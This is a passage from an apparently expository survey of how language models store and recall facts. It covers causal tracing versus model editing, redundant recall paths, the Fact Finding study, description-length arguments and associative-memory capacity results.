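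| Model and method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18, near the peak in the MLP layers' average tracing effect. Meng's group took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a layer that is good for editing a fact needn't be the one where the model stored it.

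### Does tracing predict where edits work?

The match at layer 18 is between averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues found no such match for individual facts in GPT-J. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually change.

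Hase's group got similar results when they measured success on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, as well as with another dataset and with GPT-2 XL. These checks address the possible objection that nearly all the edits worked, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

They then tried to make editing more like tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, or trained the model to give the answer it had given in the corrupted run. Another version, Fact Forcing, trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, which is very close to what tracing does. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone, and the relationship was clearest in Fact Forcing.

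Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later comparisons are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits also worked well in many of Dream's layers with small tracing effects. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. These studies compare layers with one another, as Meng's group did, so they don't show that tracing can find the right layer for a particular fact.

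*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found the opposite mismatch for facts that change over time. The researchers added a fixed vector to the model's internal state to correct its answers. In all four models they tested, adding it at an early layer where patching had almost no effect worked at least as well as adding it at the layer where patching worked best.

The same problem arises with truthfulness and attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they used a simple method to choose the change, heads selected for their link to truthfulness did far better than random ones. When they instead optimized the change for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at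 a time, and editing any one of five of them worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Comparisons with random locations can therefore also be misleading if the edits there are poor.

### Does an edit change the fact or only the answer?

The argument's last step also assumes that an edit replaces the original fact in the model. If it did, the change should carry over to whatever follows from that fact. After Niu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

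The failure with Ottawa is weak evidence against localisation. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and unedited models often fail to reverse a fact too. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because a person who believed the new statement would also apply it to tooth pain. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports failures under negation and warns that edits may rely on shortcuts unrelated to meaning.

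*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested several kinds of consequence of changing a fact and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, so the models could evidently draw at least some of the consequences, but the edits did not supply the fact in a form they could use.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, investigated why. Suppose we fine-tune a model to say that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then ask for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. The model has to recall the country and then its head of state, without writing out the intermediate step. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and before the edits they knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. Yet they answered only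 about 30% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the questions relied on their original facts.

The internal vectors suggest that this is because fine-tuning taught the model to say "Japan" without making the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" represent Japan to the later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at the end of that phrase was no closer to the model's usual representation of the new country after fine-tuning than before. When Shi replaced the vector with that representation, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%.

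Editing almost any layer may change a direct answer, but the choice of layer matters for making the new fact usable. Of the existing methods Shi tested, only AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers at the subject's name, moved this vector towards the new country. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) makes a related point about ROME. If a question depends on two edited facts, the model has to retrieve one before it can use the other, so the first must be in an earlier layer. The study addresses this by inserting copies of each fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th.

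### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can give the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 facts each from CounterFact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

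The first operation, locking, finds the layer after which the name needs no more processing. It takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and gives them unchanged to every later layer. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the later layers to process the name further. In the example, layer 9 is the earliest that works. Counting from zero, the earliest such layer was on average 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. This fits the three-step account of recall, in which early layers enrich the subject.

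The second operation, isolating, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with the same structure, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". To test layers 4 and 8, for example, the researchers:

1. Give the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly to layer 4.
2. Give layer 4's output directly to layer 8.
3. Give the layers they skip the vectors for "Bill Gates", so that those layers can't pass on anything about Merkel.

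The search starts at the embeddings and repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the example, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 produces "German", and from there the search can jump to layer 8. It stops when locking the latest output is enough to produce the right answer. Hochman's group calls the result a minimal path because the path needs every one of its layers. A second search drops the limit set by locking, so it can find paths that end later.

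| Average over prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the main path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layers in the alternative path | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

(Hochman and colleagues count the embedding as part of a path, so their path lengths are larger by one.)

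The models therefore needed several layers to recall most facts. Layer skipping is less common than the paper's title suggests, since two thirds of Llama's main paths use every layer between their first and last. The alternative paths skip many more layers, about 6 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative also gave the right answer.

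The vector at the end of a path was nearly always necessary. Replacing it and all later vectors at the name with those for the other subject made the model fail on more than 99% of prompts. But it was often not sufficient. With only this vector available to the later layers, and the other subject's vectors everywhere before it, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, the answer also depended on information that other tokens had read from the name earlier in the path.

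Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall requires several transformations of the name, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is plausible, but they ran no edits to test it. It also doesn't easily explain why edits to GPT-J worked in nearly every layer, including late ones, when the main paths in these newer models end so early. The suggestion that an edit can override other layers explains the late edits better, and both explanations may be right.

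The model produced answers through the alternative paths only when the researchers forced it to, and nobody knows whether it uses them in a normal run. They could be a form of self-repair or leftovers from training. Where these paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier vector for the right subject instead of vectors for another person, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later on average, while the main paths barely changed. The search may also miss many other paths, because it stops after finding one alternative.

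### Needed, sufficient and stored

These experiments support three different claims about a component, and the localisation argument moves between them.

| Claim | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| Needed here | The model loses the answer when we remove the component's contribution |
| Sufficient here | The answer comes back when we restore only this component, or survives when we keep only it |
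| Stored here | The component's own weights turn a vector that lacks the attribute into one that contains it |

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient for recalling a fact depends on the prompt and the rest of the model. A layer can be necessary along one path but dispensable if another path can produce the same answer. Restoring a vector can be enough to recover the answer because later layers still work normally. Neither result identifies the weights that connect "Merkel" to "German", and neither does a successful edit.

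The localisation claim still holds at a scale broader than a layer or a set of neurons. In the GPT models, MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network contribute much of the recall when they process the end of the subject's name. Hase and colleagues accept this. The early ends of the main paths in Llama and Qwen are also consistent with it, but those experiments tested whole layers, so they don't separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention.

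To show that a fact is stored in a smaller part of that region, researchers would have to follow the name through the weights and find the step at which "German" first appears. There may be no single such step, because five layers could each add some evidence for "German" without any of them adding enough alone. In that case, only the five together would store the fact.

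## Why are stored facts harder to reverse-engineer than algorithms?

In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about trying to work out how a model's weights turn an athlete's name into the athlete's sport. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, but write that they "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of their goal, which was to explain how those layers work. They also argue that a lookup may have no explanation of the kind that works for induction heads.

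### From a language model to five MLP layers

The team used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that did the task well, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example about golf and then gave an athlete's name. The team included only athletes whose sport the model predicted with a probability above 50%, to limit the number of lucky guesses. (A model that knew nothing about 1,000 athletes would still guess about 333 of their sports correctly.)

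They then simplified the model in four steps:

1. They replaced the end of the model. One head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name, and the next five most important heads get much of their information from it. Combining this head's OV matrix with the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives a linear readout that can stand in for everything after that point.
2. They removed the rest of the prompt. The model looks up the sport almost as well when it sees only the name.
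3. They replaced the output of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages. By then, the heads in layers 0 and 1 have already brought the tokens of the name together.
4. For names of two tokens, they replaced the first two layers with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| With the linear readout | 98% |
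| Name only, no attention after layer 1 | Up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| Two-token names, with a sum as the input | 86% |

The last row covers a different set of athletes, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Everything around the lookup turned out to be simple. The lookup itself remained to be explained: about 50,000 neurons in the MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn the sum of two vectors into a vector that contains the sport.

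### Two hypotheses about the lookup

These layers have to do something that no linear function can. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. If a score *f* simply adds up a contribution from each token, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both names on the left score above some threshold, at least one of the names on the right does too. The model therefore has to compute a logical AND, which is true only when both tokens are present. A single neuron can do this with ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

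A separate neuron for each athlete would be easy to read but wasteful. Google DeepMind first considered a hypothesis called single-step detokenisation, in which athletes share neurons. Each neuron recognises certain names directly from their tokens and adds everything the model has stored about those people. The experiments contradicted three predictions of this hypothesis:

- The five layers should work side by side, without using one another's output. But replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with an average made the model much worse, especially for connections from layer 2.
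- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The one moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 for his NBA draft and 1992 for his Olympics.
- The neurons that affect the answer directly should compute the AND themselves. But most of it was already present in their input.

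The last result depends on a measure of how far a quantity *E* behaves like an AND:

$$E(\text{both tokens}) - E(\text{first name only}) - E(\text{surname only}) + E(\text{neither})$$

This measure is 1 for an AND, 0 for anything linear and −1 for an OR. The team calculated what share of a neuron's total, measured after its nonlinearity, came from the nonlinearity itself. The median share was about 23%, so much of the total must have come from earlier layers. The team is cautious about this experiment because it takes differences of differences and required many subjective choices.

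Their other hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that early layers turn each name into an almost random code, or hash, and later layers match the codes to sports. The codes for Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan would be nearly at right angles, although the names share a token. Because a name's code is no longer a sum of contributions from its tokens, a neuron could respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to Michael Duncan.

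| What pure hashing predicts | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read the sport from the early layers, and then accuracy jumps | Accuracy rises fairly smoothly, with a clear increase between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Their outputs are larger for known names |
| Early layers break up the sum of the two tokens | Most MLP outputs are 60–70% of the way to losing this additive structure |

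The strict version is therefore false, but the early layers might partly hash names while also storing some information about them. The evidence broadly fits this looser version, which is very hard to refute.

It can be hard to tell whether a neuron looks up a fact or merely amplifies what earlier layers have computed. In one experiment, researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. A neuron that responds to baseball players still ranked them above other athletes about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the neuron could be using information unique to each athlete or, if the vectors are noisy, part of a common "plays baseball" direction that the removal left behind.

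### Is there anything to find between the name and the sport?

Google DeepMind explains the failure by what it takes to memorise a table. The explanation distinguishes macrofeatures, which many examples share and which could help with new ones, from microfeatures, which describe a single example or a small group, such as "is Michael Jordan". The argument has five steps:

1. A circuit explanation divides a computation into simple operations on features that mean something for the task.
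2. In a pure memorisation task, known examples are no help with new ones, apart from showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell us Donovan Mitchell's team.
3. Such a task has no macrofeatures that help to find the answer, because we could use them to make better guesses about new examples. ("Plays basketball" doesn't count, since it becomes available only after the lookup.)
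4. The internal states that determine the answer must therefore be combinations of microfeatures with no simpler description.
5. The only complete explanation is then the list of all inputs and their answers.

We can always describe a neuron by listing its activation for each input. If its activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it represents "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge", plus a similar term for every other athlete. We could also list the activations of an image model's neuron that detects vertical edges, but the words "vertical edge" can replace that list, whereas pure memorisation has no shorter description.

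Many tasks lie between memorising and generalising. The team compares three kinds, using the task of learning the colours of points on a plane for two of them:

| Kind of task | Example | What the internal steps could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Points whose colours form a checkerboard | The square that a point is in |
| Pure memorisation | Points with random colours | Individual points or arbitrary groups of them |
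| Memorisation with rules of thumb | English plurals, which usually add "s" but include "children" | The rule, but not the exceptions |

Recalling an athlete's sport is close to pure memorisation, but the last token of the name gives some information about the sport, and the model may also use the name's cultural origin.

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. Nobody could derive the numbers in a printed phone book from rules, yet looking one up involves meaningful steps. We go to the first letter of the name, then the second, although neither letter has anything to do with the number. The team replies that a network doesn't need to represent features like these, but training might produce them anyway.

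The team considers that the lookup might be organised in some way even if its internal states mean nothing. For example, each neuron could make a weak, independent guess, and the layers could add up the guesses. They don't know how to search for such schemes efficiently, because ruling one out leaves many similar ones. The argument is a good reason not to expect readable steps, but it doesn't prove there are none. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found them no easier to interpret.

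The most natural intermediate step would be the person's identity. Hochman and colleagues looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by inserting the vector from the end of a name into a different prompt and checking whether the model could write out the full name. This worked for only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The test can miss identities that the models represent in another form, but the results don't suggest that recall usually passes through an identity. Even if it did, an identity is a microfeature, so we would still need a separate entry for each person.

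### How short can an explanation be?

A counting argument makes the problem more precise. Suppose a table gives one of *V* equally likely answers for each of *N* subjects, with no pattern. There are $V^N$ possible tables, and a description has to distinguish the right one from all the others. Fewer than $2^k$ descriptions are shorter than *k* bits, so describing a typical table takes about

$$\log_2 V^N = N \log_2 V \text{ bits}$$

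For 10,000 names and three sports, this is 10,000 × 1.585, or about 15,850 bits. Some tables happen to have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but fewer than one in 500 million can be shortened by even 30 bits. Allowing mistakes also shortens the description, but one that gets 86% of the names right still needs about 8,600 bits.

Real facts usually have some regularities, which reduce the total. If a rule gives the right answer for a share *p* of the subjects, we need to describe the rule, mark the exceptions and give their answers:

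$$\text{rule} + N\left[H(p) + (1-p)\log_2(V-1)\right], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose 10,000 people come from 50 equally common countries. Storing their nationalities without a rule takes about 56,400 bits. If we can guess the country from the name 80% of the time, storing the exceptions takes about 18,400 bits, plus the bits needed to record which names suggest which countries. The rule shortens the description by up to two thirds, but it is still longer than the whole table of sports.

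Language models do seem to use such rules. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and judged that 510 of them probably allow such a guess.

They then compared stored facts with guesses about invented people, for whom the model can't have stored anything. For stored facts, causal tracing pointed clearly to the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, as it had for Meng's group, but for invented people it didn't point clearly to any position. When they mixed stored facts with two kinds of guess, the average looked like the result for stored facts, although these made up only a third of the prompts. Earlier studies of recall may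 therefore have included many guesses that didn't show in their averages. The comparison is imperfect because some guesses pass the filters and the GPT-2 XL set has only 191 stored facts.

### The method and the contents

The counting argument sets a minimum length for describing a table's contents, but not for describing how to look things up in it. A program can search a table of any size with one line of code. For a language model, a short description of the lookup method would explain how a name selects the right entry and how the model keeps entries separate when they share weights.

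*Fact Finding* couldn't explain how the model recalls each athlete's sport. The method is hidden among roughly 250 million weights that the model also uses for many other purposes. The size of the table of facts doesn't explain the failure, because the sports of 1,500 athletes take less than 300 bytes and the researchers knew all of them.

A short method can be built into a model from the start. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a table called Engram to a language model. It works much like hash and lookup:

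1. Take the last two or three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Use fixed formulas to turn them into row numbers.
3. Fetch the vectors in those rows.
4. Compare them with the current residual stream, and add more or less of them depending on how well they fit.

These steps stay the same however large the table is, and the researchers ran one with 100 billion parameters. But knowing the steps isn't enough to interpret the table's contents, because each row contains a learned vector, unrelated phrases can share a row, and later layers still have to turn the vectors into an answer.

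### Arithmetic has a short rule, but models don't follow it

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for a general method of doing arithmetic in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and instead found a large collection of rough rules. This is unexpected if facts are hard to reverse-engineer because their tables have no short description. Arithmetic does have one, since the method of addition taught in schools covers all of the about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000.

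They first used activation patching to find a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The circuit's average faithfulness in Llama3-8B was 0.96. Attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Only about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers are necessary for any one operation.

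Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and promote answers that fit it. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Suppose another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165. The right answer, 158, is the only number that all three promote. No single neuron has to calculate it, just as no single component has to identify "Italy" in additive recall.

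Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of pattern, such as ranges and remainders, and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. To test the types, they removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. However, the tests covered only patterns that people had thought of. The models also represent each number up to some limit as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might use a method closer to the one taught in schools.

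So even when a task has a short rule, the model's way of doing it may not have a short explanation. But the arithmetic neurons are much easier to describe than the athlete neurons, because numbers have macrofeatures that are relevant to the answer, such as whether they are even.

### Do recall and reasoning use different weights?

If facts and algorithms were different in kind, a model might store them in different places. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by dividing weight matrices according to how widely the model uses each part. It estimated this from curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. When many texts depend on a direction, changing the weights along it worsens predictions on all of them, so the average curvature is high. A direction that only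 a few memorised texts need has low average curvature, because changing it has little effect on most texts.

For each matrix *W*, the researchers collected statistics on its inputs and on the gradients at its outputs, using about 20 million tokens. These statistics supply input directions $v_j$ and output directions $u_i$, and an estimate of the curvature for every pair. They then rebuilt the matrix from the set *S* of pairs with the highest curvature:

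$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left(u_i^{\top} W v_j\right) u_i v_j^{\top}$$

They kept 60% of the total curvature in three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
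| Questions that require stored facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Stored facts depend more on narrowly used directions than logical reasoning does. After the edit, accuracy fell most on less common kinds of fact: it dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities. Arithmetic accuracy fell even more than factual accuracy. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

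The weights therefore don't divide neatly into facts and procedures. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or needs rarely used directions to calculate exactly. A collection of narrow rules like those in Llama would fit the second explanation. The percentages don't show how much of the model's factual recall depends on such directions overall, because the researchers edited only three layers, chosen for their effect on memorised text.

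*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports a cleaner division. Disabling the components linked to recall reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling those linked to reasoning reduced accuracy by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. But the study used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, while the methods section describes experiments on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper also concludes that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning, but two of the three layers that consistently favoured reasoning were layers 1 and 2.

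The prompts are another problem. Some of the reasoning prompts contain the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about which continent Paris is in. The answer is already in the prompt, so the comparison may partly be between recalling an answer and copying it. Other reasoning prompts are long linguistic puzzles, which are very different in form from a short factual question.

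Such differences can be misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), simple classifiers used a model's internal vectors to distinguish three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in prompt format explained all of their accuracy. Earlier work found that a single direction separates reasoning prompts from recall prompts, but *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that studying one version of a model can't show whether that direction stays the same after further training.

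Recall and reasoning also help each other. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering can let models produce correct answers they almost never reach otherwise, even with many attempts. Most of the improvement came from better recall, not from breaking questions into steps. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Mentioning false facts makes the final answer less accurate.

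The clearest separation between stored facts and other computation is in a model designed to separate them. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the model's Engram table, it kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They warn that removing a part the model was trained with can disrupt it in other ways, so they rely mainly on these two results, which are the extremes. The experiment shows that much factual knowledge can be moved into a separate table, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers already store facts separately.

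### A difference of degree

Facts and algorithms are two ends of a scale. The right answers to a task have some shortest description, which can contain both rules and exceptions. For continuing a repeated sequence, that description is almost entirely rules. For English plurals and people's nationalities it is a mixture, and for athletes' sports it is mostly exceptions. Only a completely random table is different in kind, because no method could shorten it, and few real facts are that random.

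A model's position on this scale can differ from its task's, as arithmetic shows. Training rewards correct predictions, so a model can end up with thousands of narrow rules where one general rule would do. People can still read many of those rules if the inputs share relevant properties, but athletes' names share few.

A short account of how models look up facts may still be possible, even if nobody can shorten the list of facts itself. With it, researchers could identify the weights that connect "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" and predict which other facts would change if they altered those weights, but they would still need a list to know which sport each athlete plays.

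## In what form could weights hold many facts?

Theorists have worked out two main ways a model could hold many facts in its weights. In an associative memory, a weight matrix or an MLP holds all the facts added together. In geometric recall, each subject's vector already contains the subject's attributes, and the MLP only picks out the one relevant to the prompt. Most of the evidence for both comes from proofs and small models.

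### Adding facts together in one matrix

Suppose that fact *i* links a key vector $k_i$, which represents a subject, to a value vector $v_i$, which represents its attribute. An associative memory adds up one simple matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

To look up fact *j*, we multiply this matrix by its key. If all keys have length one, then $k_j \cdot k_j = 1$ and the result is

$$W k_j = \sum_i (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

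The first term is the right attribute, and the rest is interference from every other fact whose key overlaps with $k_j$. The memory returns the attribute whose vector has the largest dot product with this output.

Keys at right angles don't interfere, but a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* of them. Here are three facts in two dimensions:

| Subject | Key | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
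| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | Paris | (1, 0) |
| Space Needle | (0.6, 0.8) | Seattle | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, −0.8) | Seattle | (0, 1) |

The matrix for the first two facts is on the left, and the matrix for all three is on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two facts, the Eiffel Tower's key gives Paris a score of 1 and Seattle a score of 0.6. With three, Seattle's score rises to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the memory wrongly returns Seattle. Neither overlap is large enough to cause this error alone, but both add to Seattle's score. Single weights are also hard to interpret. The one in the bottom right corner is zero even though two facts contribute to it, because the 0.8 from the Space Needle and the −0.8 from the market cancel.

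No other matrix can store these three facts with these keys. The two Seattle keys add up to 1.2 times the Eiffel Tower's key, so any matrix that scores Seattle above Paris for both of them must also do so for the Eiffel Tower. An MLP can store all three facts because it is nonlinear. If it squared the overlaps before adding them, Seattle would score 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 for the Eiffel Tower, below Paris's score of 1, and the other two facts would also come out right.

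### How many facts fit?

Random vectors in a space with $d$ dimensions are nearly at right angles when $d$ is large, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. When we look up one fact, each of the other stored facts adds the product of two such overlaps to a wrong answer's score. Each product has a size of about $1/d$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For *N* facts, these products partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the right answer scores about 1. The memory should therefore work as long as *N* is well below $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix.

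Suppose a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns stores 10,000 facts with different answers. The typical interference is 0.1, and even the largest of the 100 million wrong scores should be only about 0.6. If the keys had to be at right angles, the matrix could hold only 1,000 facts.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that the number of facts can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, up to powers of the logarithm of *N*, both for a single matrix and for an MLP. The proofs assume random, fixed vectors for subjects and attributes. For the single matrix, each subject must also have a different attribute. If many share one, as in the Seattle example, the capacity can fall to about *d*. The MLP version raises the overlaps to a higher power, which makes small ones nearly vanish. Nichani and colleagues also used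 a version of the counting argument in the previous section to show that no other scheme can do much better.

They then considered a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP, which has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. It can answer every question if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts. If the MLP stores the facts, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. If attention stores them, the heads map the subject to the sum of all its attributes and the relation to the sum of all its possible answers, and only the right answer is in both sums. This second method is very similar to the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

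The proofs for this transformer assume that different relations never share an answer. The attention version clearly needs this assumption. If someone was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, her name supports both countries and so does each relation, so combining the name with a relation doesn't single out the right country.

In small models trained on this task, the number of facts memorised grew linearly with the total number of parameters. Extra attention parameters could make up for missing MLP parameters, so the share of facts that attention could hold was not fixed.

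Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, argues that the rank of a database is a better measure of what an attention layer has to store than the number of facts. He represents the database as a three-dimensional table with a 1 for every true combination of subject, relation and answer. Its rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the table. One example has eight facts but a rank of only 5, partly because two of its three people live in the country where they were born. An attention layer can use such regularities. Wong also found that the layer's capacity depends more on the size of its value and output matrices than on that of its query and key matrices. Like the experiments by Nichani's group, his analysis concerns toy models, so neither study shows what share of the facts in a full language model is held in attention.

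### Building a memory without training

A bound that matches the information limit (the minimum set by counting) "up to powers of the logarithm" can still be far above it. The proven bound for the MLP exceeds the limit by a factor of about the 11th power of the logarithm, which for 1,000 possible answers is more than a billion if taken literally. In practice the construction does much better than its bound, but still far worse than a trained MLP.

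Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found a more efficient way to calculate an MLP's weights directly from a table of facts:

1. Give each possible answer a short code, using a random matrix. The length of the codes grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.
2. Choose one of the MLP's two input matrices at random (modern MLPs often have two, one of which acts as a gate). Then solve a set of linear equations for the other, so that every key produces exactly the code of its answer.
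3. Use the random matrix again to expand the code into a full-length vector that scores highest with the right answer.

If the answers' vectors are well separated, the number of parameters the two-part design needs grows at the same rate as the information limit but stays well above it. MLPs trained by gradient descent stored the same facts with about a twentieth of the parameters. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design but trained both parts, it needed only about four times as many parameters as the MLPs. A short code followed by an expansion is therefore a fairly efficient way to store facts, although these results don't show that ordinary training produces it.

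Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, took the squared-overlap approach. For *F* facts, *m* neurons and vectors of length *d*, they proved that the right answer beats every other by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where *C* is a constant and both keys and values point in random directions. The second term is the interference, and it has the same form as the estimate above, with *md* in place of $d^2$. A version that fits its weights to the particular keys and values needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. These comparisons count parameters and not bits. If each parameter has limited precision, the total number of bits exceeds the information limit by another logarithmic factor.

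Inside a transformer, the correct answer must score well above the alternatives, because attention mixes some of the surrounding tokens into the key. Garcia and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer could use a stored table reliably only once the correct answers had a clear margin.

They also proved that almost any MLP can be rewritten as an associative memory of this general kind. This result is not strong evidence about language models, because it is an algebraic identity that also holds for an MLP that follows a general rule and stores no facts.

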